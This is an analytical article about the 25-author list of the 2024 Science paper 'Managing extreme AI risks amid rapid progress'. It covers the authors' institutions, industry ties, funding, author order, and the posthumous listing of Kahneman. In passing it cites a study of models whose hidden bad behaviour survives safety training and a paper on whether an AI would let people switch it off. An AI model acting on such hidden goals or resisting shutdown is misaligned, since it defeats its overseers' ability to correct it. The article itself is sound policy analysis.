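# The Author List of "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress": Who Was on It, Why, and How It Was Read

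## The paper, its forerunners and its twenty-five authors

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, is a four-page article on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments and companies should do about them. The journal *Science* published it online on 20 May 2024 and in print four days later. Three of its 25 authors hold the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and four work in China. The list also includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

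The authors use "extreme AI risks" to mean harms on the scale of mass loss of life, or an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Others had warned of such harms before. When a first version of the paper came out in October 2023, TIME observed that its recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts from that May. On TIME's reading, the authors were lending their names to a view already common among AI policy researchers who worried about extreme risks. If that is right, the author list deserves as much attention as the text, including who the authors were, why they appeared together, and what a reader or a government could reasonably conclude from that.

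### What the authors ask for

The authors want major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system will not cause harm. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as aviation already does with manufacturers. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be prepared to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy, halt work when worrying capabilities appear, and require security that can withstand state-employed hackers. Strict rules would take effect automatically once AI passed set milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. All this would require well-funded expert oversight bodies. The University of Oxford's accompanying press release, *World leaders still need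 to wake up to AI risks*, compares the US AI Safety Institute's budget of 10 million dollars a year with the Food and Drug Administration's 6.7 billion.

The authors consider the matter urgent because they think AI systems could outperform people across many critical domains within the current decade or the next, and that governments must take this possibility seriously. They estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

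Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar among the authors, specified that the one-third figure applies to AI research budgets and that the money should be comparable to what the same organisations spend on making AI more capable. The journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), shortened this in its release to a third of "their budgets", which would be a much larger sum for a large technology company. Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* carries that release.

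Licensing drew the sharpest objection. Some AI developers and commentators argued publicly that a licence would favour large companies because only they could afford one. Bengio told TIME this was "completely false" because the burden would fall only on companies building the largest and most capable models. His answer works for small firms building modest systems, but less well for a newcomer that wants to build the most capable models and would have far less money than an established company to handle the same paperwork.

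### Two statements from 2023

Two shorter texts preceded "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress." In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training, for at least six months, any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter was open for public signature, and tens of thousands of people signed it, according to TIME. They included Bengio; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who later co-wrote the *Science* paper; and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. The signatories TIME mentions do not include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the three companies whose work the letter most directly concerned.

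Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did sign the second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, along with the heads of the smaller firms Inflection AI and Stability AI. The San Francisco non-profit released the statement in May 2023. It consists of a single sentence: reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing was less open than in March. People could submit their names through a form on the Center's web page, but the published list shows that signatories needed a level of standing that tens of thousands of them could not have had. The Center presented the signatories as "AI experts and public figures" and sorted them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group included a US congressman, an Apollo astronaut and the musician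 Grimes. TIME counted more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders on the list.

By signing this sentence, at least 14 of the *Science* paper's 25 authors had already shown publicly that they took the worst outcomes seriously. They included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The longer paper also drew at least one person who had stayed away from the previous open letters, Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist and company founder. He told TIME that he had found the letters too alarming and preferred the new paper's cautious optimism. Russell said that governments had by then accepted that the risks were real and were asking the AI community what to do, and that the paper was an answer. The extinction statement could not have served that purpose because it contained no policy proposals.

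### From the October preprint to *Science*

The paper first appeared as a preprint, a version that authors make public before a journal publishes it. The preprint was titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* and dates from 24 October 2023, according to a 2023 notice of the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. It then had 24 authors. TIME at first called it an open letter, but corrected this to "paper" the same day.

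The first version came out eight days before the first international AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The *Science* version came out one day before the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Whether or not the journal chose that date with the summit in mind, the people publicising the paper used the timing. In its press release, Oxford argued that world leaders had promised at Bletchley to govern AI responsibly but had since done too little. Philip Torr, an Oxford author, wanted governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". In Canada, the Vector Institute also tied the publication to the Seoul meeting in *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024).

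Between the two versions, the author list grew by one name and the title gained the word "extreme". The framing also changed. In the October abstract, which IAPS's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* reproduces, the authors said they would outline risks and propose urgent priorities. In the May version, they began by noting that researchers had warned of extreme risks but there was no consensus on how to manage them. They also covered events since October, such as the declaration governments signed at Bletchley.

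That admission seems to conflict with the label "consensus paper", which the University of Oxford and the Berkeley centre both used. The two are consistent only if the label means that these authors agreed with one another, not that their field did. Oxford also said in its release that the article was the first time such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for policy makers regarding advanced AI. That claim, which comes from the authors' own side, depends on the word "priorities", because the extinction statement had a far larger and more international set of names but set no priorities beyond its one sentence.

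### A Policy Forum article, probably peer reviewed

AAAS called the article a Policy Forum, which is a section of *Science* for pieces on the policy implications of research. *Engaging policy in science writing*, a study by Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts of all 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015, quotes the publisher's instructions, which accept opinion but say authors should acknowledge other views. It adds that the articles are edited and "in many cases" peer reviewed by independent specialists before publication.

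The article was probably peer reviewed, though neither record of this comes from *Science* itself. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where two of the authors work, and Oxford's repository both list it as peer reviewed, but universities often apply that label to everything in a given journal. The Oxford entry also gives 9 September 2023 as the date the journal accepted the text. That must be a mistake, because the preprint appeared more than six weeks later and the revised manuscript cites work from April 2024. Peer review would also mean less here than for an experiment, because reviewers of a Policy Forum can check that the facts are sound and the argument is fair, but cannot certify that a third of research budgets is the right share.

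### The twenty-five names

The table follows the order in which *Science* printed the authors, with the main institution of each at the time of the paper.

| Author | Institution | Country | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila and Université de Montréal | Canada | Deep learning |
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto | Canada | Deep learning |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | China | Theory of computation |
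| Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley | United States | AI security and privacy |
| Pieter Abbeel | University of California, Berkeley | United States | Robotics, reinforcement learning |
| Trevor Darrell | University of California, Berkeley | United States | Computer vision |
| Yuval Noah Harari | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Israel | History |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | China | Computer vision, AI industry research |
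| Lan Xue | Tsinghua University | China | Public policy |
| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Israel | Machine learning theory |
| Gillian Hadfield | University of Toronto | Canada | Law and economics |
| Jeff Clune | University of British Columbia | Canada | Reinforcement learning |
| Tegan Maharaj | University of Toronto | Canada | Machine learning |
| Frank Hutter | University of Freiburg | Germany | Automated machine learning |
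| Atılım Güneş Baydin | University of Oxford | United Kingdom | Machine learning |
| Sheila McIlraith | University of Toronto | Canada | AI planning and reasoning |
| Qiqi Gao | East China University of Political Science and Law | China | Political science |
| Ashwin Acharya | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | United States | AI policy |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | United Kingdom | AI safety |
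| Anca Dragan | University of California, Berkeley | United States | Robotics, reinforcement learning |
| Philip Torr | University of Oxford | United Kingdom | Computer vision |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | United States | AI, AI safety |
| Daniel Kahneman | Princeton University | United States | Psychology |
| Jan Brauner | University of Oxford | United Kingdom | AI safety |
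| Sören Mindermann | University of Oxford | United Kingdom | AI safety |

By country, seven authors were in the United States, six in Canada, five in the United Kingdom, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. Mindermann, counted here under the United Kingdom, could also be counted under Canada because he listed Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, as another affiliation. That would make seven for Canada and four for the United Kingdom. Either way, more than half the authors were in North America.

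The authors cluster more tightly by university than by country. Five worked at Berkeley, four at Toronto, four at Oxford and three at Tsinghua, which puts 16 of the 25 at four universities. All four Toronto authors also belonged to the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research, as did Clune in Vancouver. People who share a department or an institute already know one another, so the list represents fewer than 25 separate circles.

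No author worked in Africa, Latin America, South Asia, South-East Asia, Australasia, Japan or South Korea, although South Korea was about to host the summit for which the paper was well timed. Oxford's release described the authors as being from "the US, China, EU, UK, and other AI powers", but Hutter was the only one from the European Union.

Three of the authors have won the Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives each year for contributions of lasting importance to computing. People often call it the Nobel Prize of the field. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 award with Yann LeCun, who is not among the authors, for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Yao won the 2000 award for fundamental work in the theory of computation, including cryptography, rather than for work on AI. Publicity for the paper did not emphasize this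 difference. When Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management posted a Chinese translation of the paper, its notice opened with the three laureates together.

Six authors came from outside computer science. Harari is a historian and best-selling author. Kahneman, who died before the *Science* version appeared, was a psychologist with a Nobel Prize in economics. The other four study how societies govern technology: Xue in public policy, Gao in political science, Hadfield in law and economics, and Acharya at a think tank for AI policy. The Oxford release opened with "twenty-five of the world's leading AI scientists", which was wrong about at least six of them. Its later phrase, "academic experts in AI and its governance", is closer but still does not describe Kahneman or Harari.

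Four governance specialists is not many for a policy article. Ruhl and colleagues counted authors from law and political science departments, government agencies, law firms and policy organisations, and found that they made up 31 to 39% of affiliations on average, depending on how specific an article's proposals were. The share here is 16%. The comparison is rough because their sample is a decade older and leans towards medicine, the environment and agriculture. Still, it suggests that the list was unusual for this part of *Science* more because of how many computer scientists it had than because of how many outsiders. Two of its four governance specialists, Xue and Gao, worked in China.

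## Who assembled the list, and whether it was independent of industry

None of the 25 authors appears to have published an account of how the group came together. The public evidence is a footnote, some publicity material and a handful of remarks, most of them from October 2023. It points fairly clearly to Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, the last two names on the list, as the people who ran the project. It gives much less indication of why any particular person joined, or whether anyone deliberately kept AI companies out.

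### The two organisers

Brauner and Mindermann are the only two of the 24 authors with asterisks by their names in the October preprint. A footnote in the copy hosted by the Center for Human-Compatible AI explains the asterisk as "equal contribution". This means that the two did comparable amounts of work and implies that they did more than most of the others, but it doesn't mean that they recruited anyone.

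Other evidence supports a leading role for Brauner and Mindermann. In its press release for the *Science* version, the University of Oxford offered journalists interviews only with them and did not mention Bengio, the first author. OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, filed its web entry for the article under "BraunerMindermann". A file name is weak evidence, but it suggests that their colleagues regarded the two as responsible for the paper.

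It is therefore reasonable to call them the organisers, as long as the word does not imply that they chose everyone else. Mindermann was much less senior than most of the people listed above him, and he works at Mila under Bengio's supervision, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Sören Mindermann* (2025). Bengio, a Turing Award winner, could expect a reply from Hinton or Kahneman more confidently than an early-career researcher could, so he may have sent some of the invitations himself even if the organisers did most of the other work.

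The only recorded change to the group is that Trevor Darrell joined between the two versions. All 24 of the October names remained. His name appears sixth, directly after two Berkeley colleagues, so the list does not simply follow the order in which people joined. Nobody has said publicly why he joined late.

### What the authors said they wanted

The fullest statement of aims is a short comment that a co-author left under the preprint on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The co-author gave three reasons for working on the paper. The first was that it brought together leading university researchers from China and Western countries, "with no participation from industry". The co-author also considered it the first detailed explanation of large-scale AI risks by a group of highly credible experts, and the first joint expert statement on what governments and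 companies should do, apart from pausing AI.

The co-author was probably Brauner. Another participant in the discussion identified the user JanB as one of the authors, and JanB (2024) announced the published version in *Paper in Science*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a related site. If Brauner wrote the comment, one of the two organisers saw the make-up of the group as a main attraction of the paper, since all three reasons depend at least partly on who the authors were.

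Even so, the comment describes a result, and its wording fits two explanations. The organisers may have decided at the start to exclude companies, or they may have noticed afterwards that nobody from the large AI laboratories was on the list and been pleased about it.

When the preprint came out, the Center for Human-Compatible AI quoted a passage, apparently from a policy supplement to it, that describes the group as "world-leading AI scientists and governance experts" from the US, China, the EU, the UK and other countries. Like the LessWrong comment, the passage stresses standing and nationality, and neither text presents the group as a cross-section of opinion on AI risk.

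Russell told TIME that the authors wanted to present clear thinking on AI safety, "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". This is a more modest claim than "no participation", because "reasonably" allows for some company ties. Bengio told the magazine he hoped the paper would help policymakers, the media and the general public understand the risks and what it would take to make AI systems do what people want.

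Abbeel is the only author on record explaining why he joined this text after staying away from earlier ones. He told TIME that he preferred its more hopeful tone, which explains why he agreed but not why anyone asked him. His explanation suggests that the wording affected who ended up on the list, because he probably would have declined a more alarming draft.

### What can only be inferred

Everything else about the selection has to be inferred, and Mindermann's career is one of the better clues. According to SCAI's profile, he had studied or worked at places including Oxford, Mila, Berkeley and Toronto's Vector Institute. Of the 23 authors other than the two organisers, 13 belonged to one of those four institutions. Some had also written together before. "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" cites a 2017 paper by Dragan, Abbeel, Russell and a fourth researcher on whether an AI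 system would let people switch it off. It also cites two papers from 2023, one on the harms of AI agents, whose authors include Krueger and Maharaj, and one on international institutions, whose authors include Bengio and Hadfield.

The most likely explanation is that the invitations began with people whom the organisers or Bengio already knew. But Berkeley, Toronto, Oxford and Montreal are all major centres of AI research, so anyone looking for eminent academics would have found many of the same names even without personal connections.

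Personal networks explain less about the other ten, who include all four authors in China as well as Harari and Kahneman. The best clue to why they were chosen is a list of "notable co-authors" in Oxford's press release. It includes well-known people in reinforcement learning, AI security, computer vision and automated machine learning, the writers of two standard textbooks, and three "department-leading" legal scholars and social scientists. It describes Harari as one of the world's most influential public intellectuals, and Kahneman as a Nobel laureate and the world's most-cited economist. The list could reflect a plan to have a famous name from each field, but someone could equally have sorted the names this way for journalists after the group had formed. The release doesn't cite any work on AI as a reason for including Harari or Kahneman, and no public statement by the organisers explains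 why they were included.

Shared opinion must also have shaped the list. At least 14 of the authors had already signed the extinction statement, and nobody who rejected the paper's main claims could have signed it. The published list doesn't show whether the organisers invited sceptics who refused or never invited any. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, had publicly dismissed fears of human extinction from AI, and he worked for Meta. Either his opinions or a rule against company employees would have kept him off the list, so his absence is no evidence that such a rule existed.

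### Who worked for AI companies

"No participation from industry" could mean that no author worked for an AI developer, that no author had a financial or advisory interest in one, or that no developer had paid for an author's research. Whether the phrase is accurate depends on which meaning applies and on whether "industry" covers every company that makes AI products or only the few that build the most powerful general-purpose systems.

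In the *Science* version, seven of the 25 authors disclosed commercial ties.

| Author | Company and role | Kind of tie | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Mobileye (driver assistance), chief technology officer | Employment | Current at publication |
| Anca Dragan | Google DeepMind, unspecified appointment | Employment | Began after "the manuscript was written" |
| Dawn Song | Oasis Labs (data privacy), president | Executive role | Current at publication |
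| Pieter Abbeel | Covariant (robotics), co-founder; AIX Ventures, investment partner | Executive role and financial interest | Current at publication |
| Trevor Darrell | Prompt AI (computer vision), co-founder | Financial interest | Current at publication |
| Jeff Clune | Google DeepMind, senior research adviser | Advisory role | Current at publication |
| Gillian Hadfield | OpenAI, senior policy adviser | Advisory role | 2018 to 2023 |

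If "industry" means any company that makes AI products, the claim was false when the preprint came out, because Abbeel was then president and chief scientist of Covariant as well as a Berkeley professor. TIME reported this in its article on the paper, which the LessWrong comment recommended as useful background, so the co-author is unlikely to have meant that nobody on the list had a company job. The co-author more likely meant that nobody came from the leading developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

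On that reading, the claim was true of employment in October 2023, when none of the disclosed roles was a job at a leading developer. It was out of date by May 2024 because Dragan had joined Google DeepMind, although the paper still listed only Berkeley as her institution.

The phrase "after the manuscript was written" in the disclosure must refer to an earlier draft. The final text cites work from April 2024 and a March 2024 Google DeepMind study, on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, that has Dragan among its authors. She had probably joined the company while her co-authors on the *Science* paper were still revising it. This is not a serious mark against the paper, since she had put her name to nearly all of its proposals in October.

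### Advisers, founders and a former employee

If advisory roles count, the claim is false even for the leading developers. Clune advised Google DeepMind. Hadfield had advised OpenAI for about five years, until sometime in 2023, the year of the preprint. She also sat on a steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies.

Hinton had a closer tie than either of them, but it had ended. He left Google in May 2023, less than six months before the preprint, according to press coverage described in *Brave (in a) new world*, an article on medical chatbots. The disclosures include Hadfield's past role at OpenAI but not Hinton's years at Google or Ya-Qin Zhang's earlier career in industry research. The omission hardly matters in Hinton's case, because newspapers around the world had reported his departure together with his warnings about AI.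 If anything, leaving a well-paid post before speaking out makes him look more independent.

Oxford's press release described the group as "academic experts" and mentioned no author's company role. It presented Shalev-Shwartz as a textbook author and Clune as a professor. Both descriptions are correct, but a journalist working from the release alone would have had no reason to ask about Mobileye or Google DeepMind. The disclosures were at the end of the paper itself.

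The companies founded by people on the list, Covariant, Prompt AI and Oasis Labs, were small next to the developers that the paper proposed to regulate, and none was known for building general-purpose systems. Their founders might gain from a boom in AI or lose from heavy regulation, and either would be a reason to prefer milder proposals than the paper's. If these ties affected the text, they probably softened it.

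### Research money

The authors disclosed very little about research funding. Bengio, Clune, Hadfield and McIlraith reported holding chairs from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. They named no funding source for the paper itself.

One of the organisers had an undisclosed link to a leading developer. Google DeepMind funded Mindermann's doctorate at Oxford, according to SCAI. Companies often fund doctoral students in machine learning, and this need not give them any say over what a former student later writes. Still, readers would want to know about the funding, because the paper's supporters advertised its distance from industry.

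The Vector Institute, to which five of the authors belonged, is a weaker case. It receives money from the governments of Ontario and Canada and from industry sponsors, which it says come from many sectors of Canadian industry. This is very different from an AI developer paying for a particular author's work.

Money is not the only link, because researchers at universities and companies often write papers together. Bengio and colleagues cite several examples by their own members:

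- Bengio was a co-author of a May 2023 paper on testing AI models for extreme risks, which researchers at Google DeepMind led.
- Hadfield wrote a 2023 paper on AI regulation with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.
- Brauner and Mindermann were both among the authors of *Sleeper agents*, an Anthropic study from January 2024 of AI models whose hidden bad behaviour survives safety training.

Avoiding all such links would have been difficult. Companies own the most advanced systems, so researchers who want to study the dangers of those systems often have to work with the companies. An author list with no company funding or company co-authors would have left out some of the people who knew most about the subject. Later papers on AI risk instead included company scientists openly.

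Several of the paper's authors also had a stake in its proposals. They do the kind of safety research that would benefit from its one-third demand, which covers public funders as well as companies. In Oxford's release, Frank Hutter asked for "more public funding for trustworthy AI" at universities. The paper also argues that government bodies with AI expertise need far more money, and Krueger had been a research director of one, the British government's Foundation Model Task Force, in 2023. In 2024 he joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit. Acharya advised the Civic AI Security Program. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason for some skepticism, though less than a company's profits are when it gives its view of regulation.

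### The charge that licensing protects large companies

The authors had a reason to want some distance from the large developers. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate panel that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models, as *Brave (in a) new world* also records. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. When a company asks for regulation of its business, people naturally suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses the rules to its advantage. A paper with no heads of AI companies among its authors is less open to that suspicion.

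The paper still drew this suspicion because it proposed licensing the most capable future models. One objection is that large companies support regulation cynically, to shut out smaller rivals. Another is that licensing would favour large companies whatever its supporters intended, because they can best afford to comply.

Russell told TIME that the objection about motive was "utter nonsense on stilts". He said that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants open every year. This shows that a heavily regulated trade can still attract newcomers, but the objection was about what large AI companies want, which the comparison doesn't address. The comparison also applies poorly to AI, because a cafe can meet hygiene rules at modest cost, and a large chain cannot easily use those rules to keep a new cafe from opening.

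Bengio mainly addressed the effects of regulation. Besides his point that only companies building the largest models would need a licence, he argued that the capture worth worrying about was the opposite kind, in which companies weaken legislation until it does not work. The paper supports him to some extent. It recommends that regulators spare small, predictable models and academic research from undue bureaucracy, and concentrate on the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. It also cites Altman's statement that GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars, and the paperwork for a licence would be a small expense compared with that.

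Beyond paperwork, the paper would require a developer of such systems to admit outside auditors from the start of development, make a convincing safety case and protect its models against state-employed hackers. That level of security might be very expensive, and an established company could spread the cost over far more revenue than a newcomer could. The paper also suggests that regulators use the best of the companies' own safety commitments to help set standards for everyone. This would raise standards, which addresses Bengio's worry about weak laws, but it would also give the leading companies some influence over the rules for future competitors. The suggestion fits poorly with Russell's description of the paper, in Oxford's release, as a call for government regulation and "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

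The author list gives some evidence about motive. Abbeel, Darrell and Song had founded or were running smaller companies, and Abbeel was also a partner in an investment fund. If they believed that licensing would crush small AI firms, they were arguing against their own interests, though they may have expected never to need a licence. Clune's role at Google DeepMind could have given him a reason to favour large companies. But the paper's demands on safety spending and legal liability would also have applied to Google DeepMind, so the paper would be an odd way to help it.

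Readers cannot tell from the author list whom the paper's proposals would benefit. A licence designed by people with no company ties could still favour the largest developers, depending on what it cost, how quickly regulators decided and whether they accepted evidence that a newcomer could afford to produce. The authors left those details to governments.

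## Contributing to a paper and endorsing it

Readers normally assume that everyone listed as an author on a journal article helped to produce it and will answer for it, while they assume only that the people who signed an open letter agree with it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is hard to place between the two because it was a four-page journal article with 25 authors, written to state a shared position.

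### What makes someone an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) maintains one of the most widely used definitions of an author. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to do all of the following:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data;
- draft the text or review it critically for important intellectual content;
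- give final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
- agree to be accountable for the work, so that someone properly investigates any question about its accuracy.

Anyone who does only some of this belongs in the acknowledgements. The committee serves medical journals but offers its criteria to all journals. *Science* sets its own rules for authors, so the criteria are only a point of comparison here, and an author who did not meet one of them would not necessarily have broken any rule.

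People who signed the extinction statement of May 2023 didn't have to do any of this. They only had to agree with one sentence, and nobody would expect them to explain how it was written. Authors normally agree with their own paper, so authorship includes endorsement, but it is unclear whether everyone listed on the *Science* paper did more than endorse it.

It can be unclear whether everyone listed on a consensus paper meets ICMJE's first requirement, which was written for studies with a design and data. A few people can supply the paper's ideas while the others check that they agree, suggest changes and allow their names to be listed. A professor who reads two drafts, objects to a paragraph and approves the result has reviewed the text critically, but people can disagree about whether that is also a substantial contribution to the paper's conception. If the professor is famous, their agreement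 alone benefits the paper a good deal.

TIME described the co-authors as putting their names behind an existing view, which is endorsement. After correcting "open letter" to "paper", TIME still wrote that Abbeel had "signed" the paper, called Russell a co-author of "the letter", and counted the text as the year's third prominent statement signed by AI experts. Russell called it "the statement" in his comments to the magazine. None of this shows that the co-authors did little work. A policy article can be useful without being original, and somebody still has to select familiar proposals, argue for them and find wording that two dozen people will accept.

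"Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" does not include a contribution statement, a note on who did what, so there is only indirect evidence about who contributed. The omission is not suspicious in itself, because the journals that publish such notes ask for them mainly in original research.

### The order of the names

ICMJE lets authors decide the order of their names, and customs differ between fields. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. The *Science* list almost reverses this. Brauner and Mindermann, who organised the paper, come last, and the three Turing Award winners come first, including Bengio, who supervises Mindermann.

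Open letters often list the best-known names first. In a journal, the order also affects citations, because other researchers will cite the article as "Bengio et al." But fame explains only the top of this list. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, is 22nd and Kahneman, a Nobel laureate, is 23rd, behind several much less famous people. The organisers may have considered the places near the end another position of honour, as they are in many laboratory sciences, but they have not explained the order.

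Some readers took the author list at face value. Tsinghua University introduced its Chinese translation by describing the article as led by the three Turing Award winners and written with other authorities, including Kahneman, Zhang and Xue. The introduction mentions neither Brauner nor Mindermann. Bengio may well have shaped the paper a great deal, but his place on the list is not evidence of that. Being a corresponding author is not strong evidence either, since ICMJE defines that role as handling communication with the journal. For the organisers, the preprint's footnote about their equal contribution is better evidence.

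### Trevor Darrell's late arrival

Darrell joined after the text was already public, but the authors went on to rewrite much of it, so he had a real chance to contribute, even though joining late makes him look like an endorser.

If he joined after submission to *Science*, ICMJE would want the editors to obtain an explanation, along with signed agreement from him and everyone already on the list. The date he joined is not public.

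On 23 May 2024, three days after publication, JanB, who is probably Brauner, announced the published version by posting its new abstract with a list of 24 authors that left out Darrell. JanB most likely copied the names from the preprint. The omission might suggest that Darrell contributed little, but people also leave out important colleagues by mistake. We can say only that Darrell agreed with the final paper and could have worked on it.

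### Kahneman's name after his death

Daniel Kahneman died in March 2024, about two months before the article came out, and his co-authors kept his name on it. In an online discussion of the published paper, one reader objected that scientific publishing standards require a co-author to be able to consent to the final version. Nobody could ask Kahneman about edits made after his death, so the article might include claims he would not have endorsed.

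A co-author answered that Kahneman had died shortly before the paper was finished, and that he had approved everything of substance because he had approved the manuscript after peer review, before the journal's editorial comments. The authors had looked into academic norms and concluded that including him was probably standard. As far as the co-author remembered, the other authors had not gone through another round of approval for the final edits either.

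This last point helps Kahneman's case, because it means he had approved as much of the text as most of his colleagues. But if the co-author's memory is right, some living authors never formally approved the exact wording that *Science* printed, although ICMJE requires approval of the final version. Unlike Kahneman, they could still have asked to see the proofs, objected to a sentence, or publicly corrected the article later.

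Another reader thought the answer depended on what authorship was for. If Kahneman had done serious work, it would be wrong to remove his credit because he had died. But if he was listed mainly to show agreement, he should have agreed with the text as printed. This reader doubted that Kahneman had been a major contributor but still thought keeping him might be fine. The objector accepted that someone who had done serious work should stay on the list. A one-sentence footnote would have met most of the objection, and the objector suggested one saying that Kahneman had died while the paper was in preparation and might not endorse everything in it.

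The reference list confirms that someone worked on the document after his death, since it includes two papers from April 2024 and a web page accessed on 1 May. This fits the co-author's account, in which the editorial changes came last. It does not show that the argument changed. Both April papers shared authors with the *Science* paper, so an earlier draft could have cited them as forthcoming. Still, an editor can alter the force of a short article by cutting a qualification, even if every recommendation stays the same.

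The preprint, which appeared under Kahneman's name while he was alive, documents his support for the main proposals: the one-third share for safety, licences for exceptionally capable systems, legal liability for developers and readiness to pause development. For proposals the authors added later, such as safety cases and rules that take effect automatically, the evidence of his agreement is the co-author's word.

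### What publication ethics bodies advise

*Perish and publish* (Jung, Boutros and colleagues, 2022) points out that ICMJE does not mention deceased authors. Read strictly, its criteria exclude all of them, because a dead person cannot investigate a question about the work, as one criterion requires. Jung and colleagues note that someone who dies between acceptance and publication can still meet the other three. Kahneman came close to this, if he contributed substantially.

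Helgesson (2019) wrote *Authorship and the deceased* after a researcher in his department died with several papers unfinished and colleagues asked him what to do about authorship. He argues that listing a dead collaborator can be right, but not as a way of honouring a colleague. He and three other ethicists developed the argument in *Should the deceased be listed as authors?*, where they conclude that the dead can in principle meet ICMJE's criteria. They still want a strong justification, and think it grows stronger the more the person took part in the research and writing. By that standard, whether Kahneman should be listed depends on how much he did, which nobody has documented.

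The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, has been less demanding. In a case discussed at its forum, an author had died without completing the required forms after a journal accepted the manuscript. The forum asked whether the author had seen the final accepted version. When the editor said yes, the forum considered it reasonable to keep the name and suggested a footnote giving the date of death. The surviving authors decided against the footnote, and the journal did not print one.

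Publishers' rules vary just as much. According to Retraction Watch's *Highly cited scientist published dozens of papers after his death* (2024), Elsevier has no policy on acknowledging a co-author's death, Springer Nature tells authors to get approval from a representative of the deceased, and the American Chemical Society wants a note with the date. The *AMA Manual of Style*, a guide for medical writers, also recommends noting the death. Under the guide, according to Wissenschaftliche Integrität's *What to do in the case of an author passing away*, a family member, an authorised person or the corresponding author could confirm that the name belongs on the paper. Brauner or Mindermann could have confirmed this for Kahneman.

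Kahneman's case was mild compared with common practice. Jung and colleagues identified 1,439 deceased authors in the biomedical literature and 5,477 papers published after their deaths. Of the papers with a known submission date, 53% were first submitted after the author died. Of the papers whose full text they could check, only 45% mentioned the death in the acknowledgements. Kahneman lived to approve a manuscript that had already been peer reviewed, and his co-authors disclosed his death.

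A less flattering reason to list a dead colleague is that a respected name may improve a paper's chances of publication. Retraction Watch mentions this possibility in its report on Jiří Klemeš, an engineer who appeared as a co-author of at least 49 papers after he died. The *Science* paper's supporters did use Kahneman's name. The University of Oxford named four co-authors in the main text of its press release, including "the late Daniel Kahneman". But he had joined while he was alive, so his colleagues were deciding whether to remove a name already on the paper.

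"Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" ends with a note thanking Daniel Kahneman for his "remarkable contributions to this paper" and to human knowledge. The note is the only public statement that he contributed something beyond agreement, without specifying what he contributed. People write generously about colleagues who have just died, so the wording is weak evidence of how much he did. The note also omits the date of his death and the version he had approved. Keeping him on the list was the better choice, because he had approved a nearly finished text and removing him would have hidden that, but the article should have stated which version he approved.

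### Traces in the text and references

For most of the other authors, the paper itself is the only available evidence. Differences between the 2023 preprint and the 2024 version offer some hints. The table pairs works by four authors, all cited in the 2024 version, with passages that the group added or expanded. The pairings are inferences from the works' subjects and their positions in the reference list.

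| Author | Works cited in 2024 | Matching passage in 2024 | In the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Two 2024 papers, on safety cases and on auditors' access to AI models | Developers must make safety cases and give auditors full access from the start of development | No safety cases; regulators need access before deployment |
| Ashwin Acharya | A 2022 report on research in three areas of AI safety | An estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety | No estimate |
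| Lan Xue | Two articles on agile governance | Rules tighten or relax as AI progresses | Institutions must act swiftly and avoid inflexible laws |
| Gillian Hadfield | A 2019 paper on contracts and AI alignment; two 2024 papers on regulating AI agents and reporting by developers | Systems may pursue unintended goals; developers must report to regulators | Both points, in less detail |

Krueger's work is the clearest match, since two of the paper's new demands correspond to two new papers he helped write. But Brauner and Mindermann also work on AI safety and could easily have known both papers without his help.

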